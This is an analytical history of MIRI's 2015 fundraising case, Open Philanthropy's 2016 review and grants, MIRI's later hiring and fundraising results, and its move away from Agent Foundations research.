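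### The arguments for giving in 2015

Soares gave his reasons in MIRI's *Why Now Matters*, a post from the summer drive that he cited again in December. He would "very likely" take $10 million then over $20 million in five years. Money has to grow by about 15% a year to double in that time:

2^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.149

A donor who shared his view should have given at once unless they could invest at a better rate than that. At 7% a year, $10 million would have grown to only about $14 million.

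This preference came partly from Soares's forecast that alignment research would be much easier to fund in five years. The US National Science Foundation seemed likely to start funding AI safety, and Stuart Russell already had some money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Soares admitted that the money might never come, or might go to the wrong projects, as he thought had happened with nanotechnology.

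He also argued that early work would have more influence. Researchers had not yet agreed on how to approach alignment, so the people already working on it could help set the field's direction. He feared that otherwise the interest Musk and Bostrom had generated would go into short-term projects such as safer drones and driverless cars. If MIRI waited until 2018 to scale up, it might already have missed several big opportunities.

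The two claims are easy to confuse. If money will be plentiful later, a later dollar matters less to MIRI, but that does not make early research more valuable. Only the claim about influence gives a reason to value early research more, and it is much harder to check.

Andrew Critch, who had joined MIRI's research team in September, made a related argument during the winter drive in *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs*. He worried that the safety grants that had already arrived could pay for research that was going to happen anyway, because most academics who apply for a grant have already decided what to study and describe it in whatever terms the programme wants. The whole subject might then turn out to be a passing fad. He thought that almost nobody outside MIRI was looking for problems the field had missed, and that machine learning researchers would try to solve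 a safety problem they were shown but did not look for ways to break proposed solutions, as computer security experts do. He expected some of them to learn to do this within five years, but he did not want to wait.

Critch was describing his own employer, and his evidence was mostly what he had seen at one conference and in MIRI's office. Open Philanthropy later suspected that some FLI winners would have done similar work anyway, but that gives him little support because the suspicion concerned members of the effective altruism community, not academics repackaging old plans. His argument also has a gap, since a larger MIRI would improve other people's research only if they read and used its work.

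Jed McCaleb, who created the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, wrote a guest post for the drive called *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters*. He argued that a nonprofit's freedom from "profit obligations" would lead to safer and more neutral results. But MIRI still depended on a few rich supporters, including McCaleb, who advised it and had given it $526,316 in 2013, about half of what it usually raised in a year.

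In its winter appeal MIRI also called itself "the only organization specializing in long-term technical AI safety research". The claim was narrow enough to be defensible at the time. Critch thought fewer than a dozen people in the world worked on safety full-time, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the nearest comparison, studied many other subjects. The claim was no longer true by the end of 2016, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI were both building safety teams and Open Philanthropy had given over $5 million to start a research centre at Berkeley.

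### If big funders were coming, why should small donors give?

A donor who believed Soares's forecast that large funders were on their way could leave MIRI to them and support something else. Soares replied that the shortage of money was easing but had not ended. He said MIRI could grow steadily on what it had, but later grants could not make up for time lost in the early years.

That reply works only if MIRI could quickly turn extra money into good researchers and those researchers then changed what the rest of the field did. It also requires some confidence that MIRI was steering the field in a useful direction. One reader, who had just given $100, felt unable to judge the quality of the research and expected to be more comfortable giving once mainstream AI researchers were involved. But the reader thought a donation would have less impact by then.

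### Open Philanthropy's review

The main outside test came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy spent months deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous eighteen months, all from its Agent Foundations agenda. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. The fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on self-reference in a proof checker.

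Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each paper, and eight outside academics also reviewed the papers. One result, logical induction, had not yet been written up, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make advanced AI safer.

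Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know whether one more hire would contribute anything valuable. The review was therefore a fairly direct test of the case for growth.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers mostly found the papers nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years.

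It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid of being associated with it. This directly challenges Soares's argument, which assumed that MIRI's influence on the field would be good.

### What MIRI predicted

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published his answers, which included these probabilities for the outside reviewers' opinions:

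| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Outcome, according to Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressive |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Unimpressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

He did fairly well, and his clearest miss was in MIRI's favour, although only one outside reviewer assessed that paper. MIRI also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would have too little time to discuss the work with its researchers. If so, the reviews are weak evidence against the research. But most donors had even less contact with MIRI than the reviewers, so they had little basis for confidence either.

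Soares accepted many of the specific criticisms. He agreed that neither of the first two papers was very compelling on its own, and thought the interesting part was combining them. The method in *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relationships. For example, if a program cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two outputs must add up to at most 1. The other paper's method learns from patterns, so given enough digits of π, it should assign equal probabilities to a distant digit being a 5 or a 3. The simple ways of achieving these two properties were incompatible, and logical induction was MIRI's way of getting both.

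He attributed the main disagreement to two other views. MIRI thought it would be very hard to align highly capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. It was also more hopeful than Open Philanthropy's advisors that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI people built first. Reviewers could not settle either question by checking proofs.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 anyway

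Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about the agenda, but thought one could make a case for anything between nothing and that amount. It settled on $500,000 for one year, more than the entire winter drive had raised.

Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it did not fully trust its own verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to bring more people into the field without drawing them away from more valuable work, and it valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. In May 2016 MIRI had started a second agenda, closer to existing machine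 learning, which might turn out better. The grant was also partly a reward for MIRI's early writing on alignment, which went back to 2001, and for the time its staff had spent on the review. Many of these reasons had little to do with the mathematics that MIRI was asking its donors to fund.

Some people who knew the field well were kinder. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician familiar with Oxford's doctoral students, called the graduate-student comparison "bemusingly unfair". He thought the review gave too little credit for stating problems precisely, which can be harder than solving them. He was not convinced by MIRI's agenda, or by anyone else's, but decided in late 2016 to donate to MIRI for the first time. Other groups were now building links with mainstream AI research, and he thought they needed people more than money, while MIRI had potential recruits and had just missed a fundraising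 target. On this view, the arrival of large funders made MIRI a better choice for small donors. Cotton-Barratt knew several of MIRI's staff personally, so he was not fully independent. Dewey and Beckstead also recommended MIRI to individual donors that winter, despite the review they had just worked on.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support sooner than it had expected, awarding MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) cites a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher as a main reason. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it saw a stronger case that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. A critic who had found the 2016 review damning lost a $1,000 bet on whether the next one would be more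 favourable.

A condition of the new grant bears on the objection about small donors. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and it depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy generally avoided providing more than half of any organisation's money. MIRI therefore still needed other donors after the large funder Soares had predicted arrived.

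### Hiring and fundraising after the drive

In January 2016 MIRI had six full-time researchers and wanted about ten. In the first half of the year, it gave growth a lower priority to concentrate on settling in its new hires. By September it had seven technical research staff, including one assistant. Mihály Bárász, originally due to start in November 2015, had agreed to join but was still not a full-time employee.

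This weakens the claim that money was holding MIRI back. During the winter drive, MIRI had told donors that more funding would make it move "significantly faster" on several possible hires. A few months later, absorbing new staff was limiting its growth. MIRI might have hired more people if it had reached its $450,000 target, but something other than money again limited its growth when money was less scarce. In 2017 it planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million but spent only about $1.9 million, because more researchers left than it had expected.

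That December, MIRI planned to add around ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and said this would roughly double their number. It therefore probably had about ten research staff by then, though these may have included engineers as well as the mathematicians it had wanted in 2015.

Fundraising went better than hiring. MIRI reached Soares's income goal for mid-2017 early, passing $2 million in 2016 with the help of $500,000 from Open Philanthropy. Its autumn 2016 drive raised $589,248 from 251 donors, about $160,000 short of the $750,000 target, but year-end gifts closed the gap.

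The December 2017 fundraiser was much larger, bringing in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice MIRI's highest target. The total included a $300,000 match from three poker players and $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. About two thirds of the money arrived as cryptocurrency and only around $850,000 as ordinary currency. MIRI therefore reached its financial goals partly through good luck with its supporters' investments, which nobody had mentioned in the 2015 appeals.

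### The forecasts and the research programme since then

Soares was right that large funders would come, although MIRI's were private philanthropists rather than the public agencies he had named. Open Philanthropy alone gave it another $7.7 million in 2020. OpenAI launched ten days into the winter drive as a $1 billion research nonprofit, and in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) Soares was optimistic that it would produce new alignment research. In 2021 he added a correction saying that he had also felt "a bunch of pessimism" and had seen OpenAI mainly as a developer of more capable AI. Safety groups can now raise far more than in 2015. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that one research group received commitments in a single year worth more than four times the whole FLI grant round. MIRI wrote in the winter appeal that smarter-than-human AI "may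 be 50 years or more away", which now looks unlikely, though MIRI raised it only as a possibility. During the same drive, McCaleb expected human-level AI much sooner than most people did. Soares now believes that advanced AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026).

MIRI has since dropped most of the research that its 2015 donors paid for. Technical work was its main focus until about 2022, but MIRI (2025) now describes its two main teams as communications and governance, with a small amount of alignment research. It wants an international agreement to stop the race to build superintelligence. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2024) reported that MIRI had closed its Agent Foundations team that year and that he had lost his job as a result. In December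 2025 MIRI asked for $6 million, the same as its highest target ten years earlier. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million match, and then received $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign to warn the public about extinction. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) criticised the campaign for never explaining what superintelligence is.
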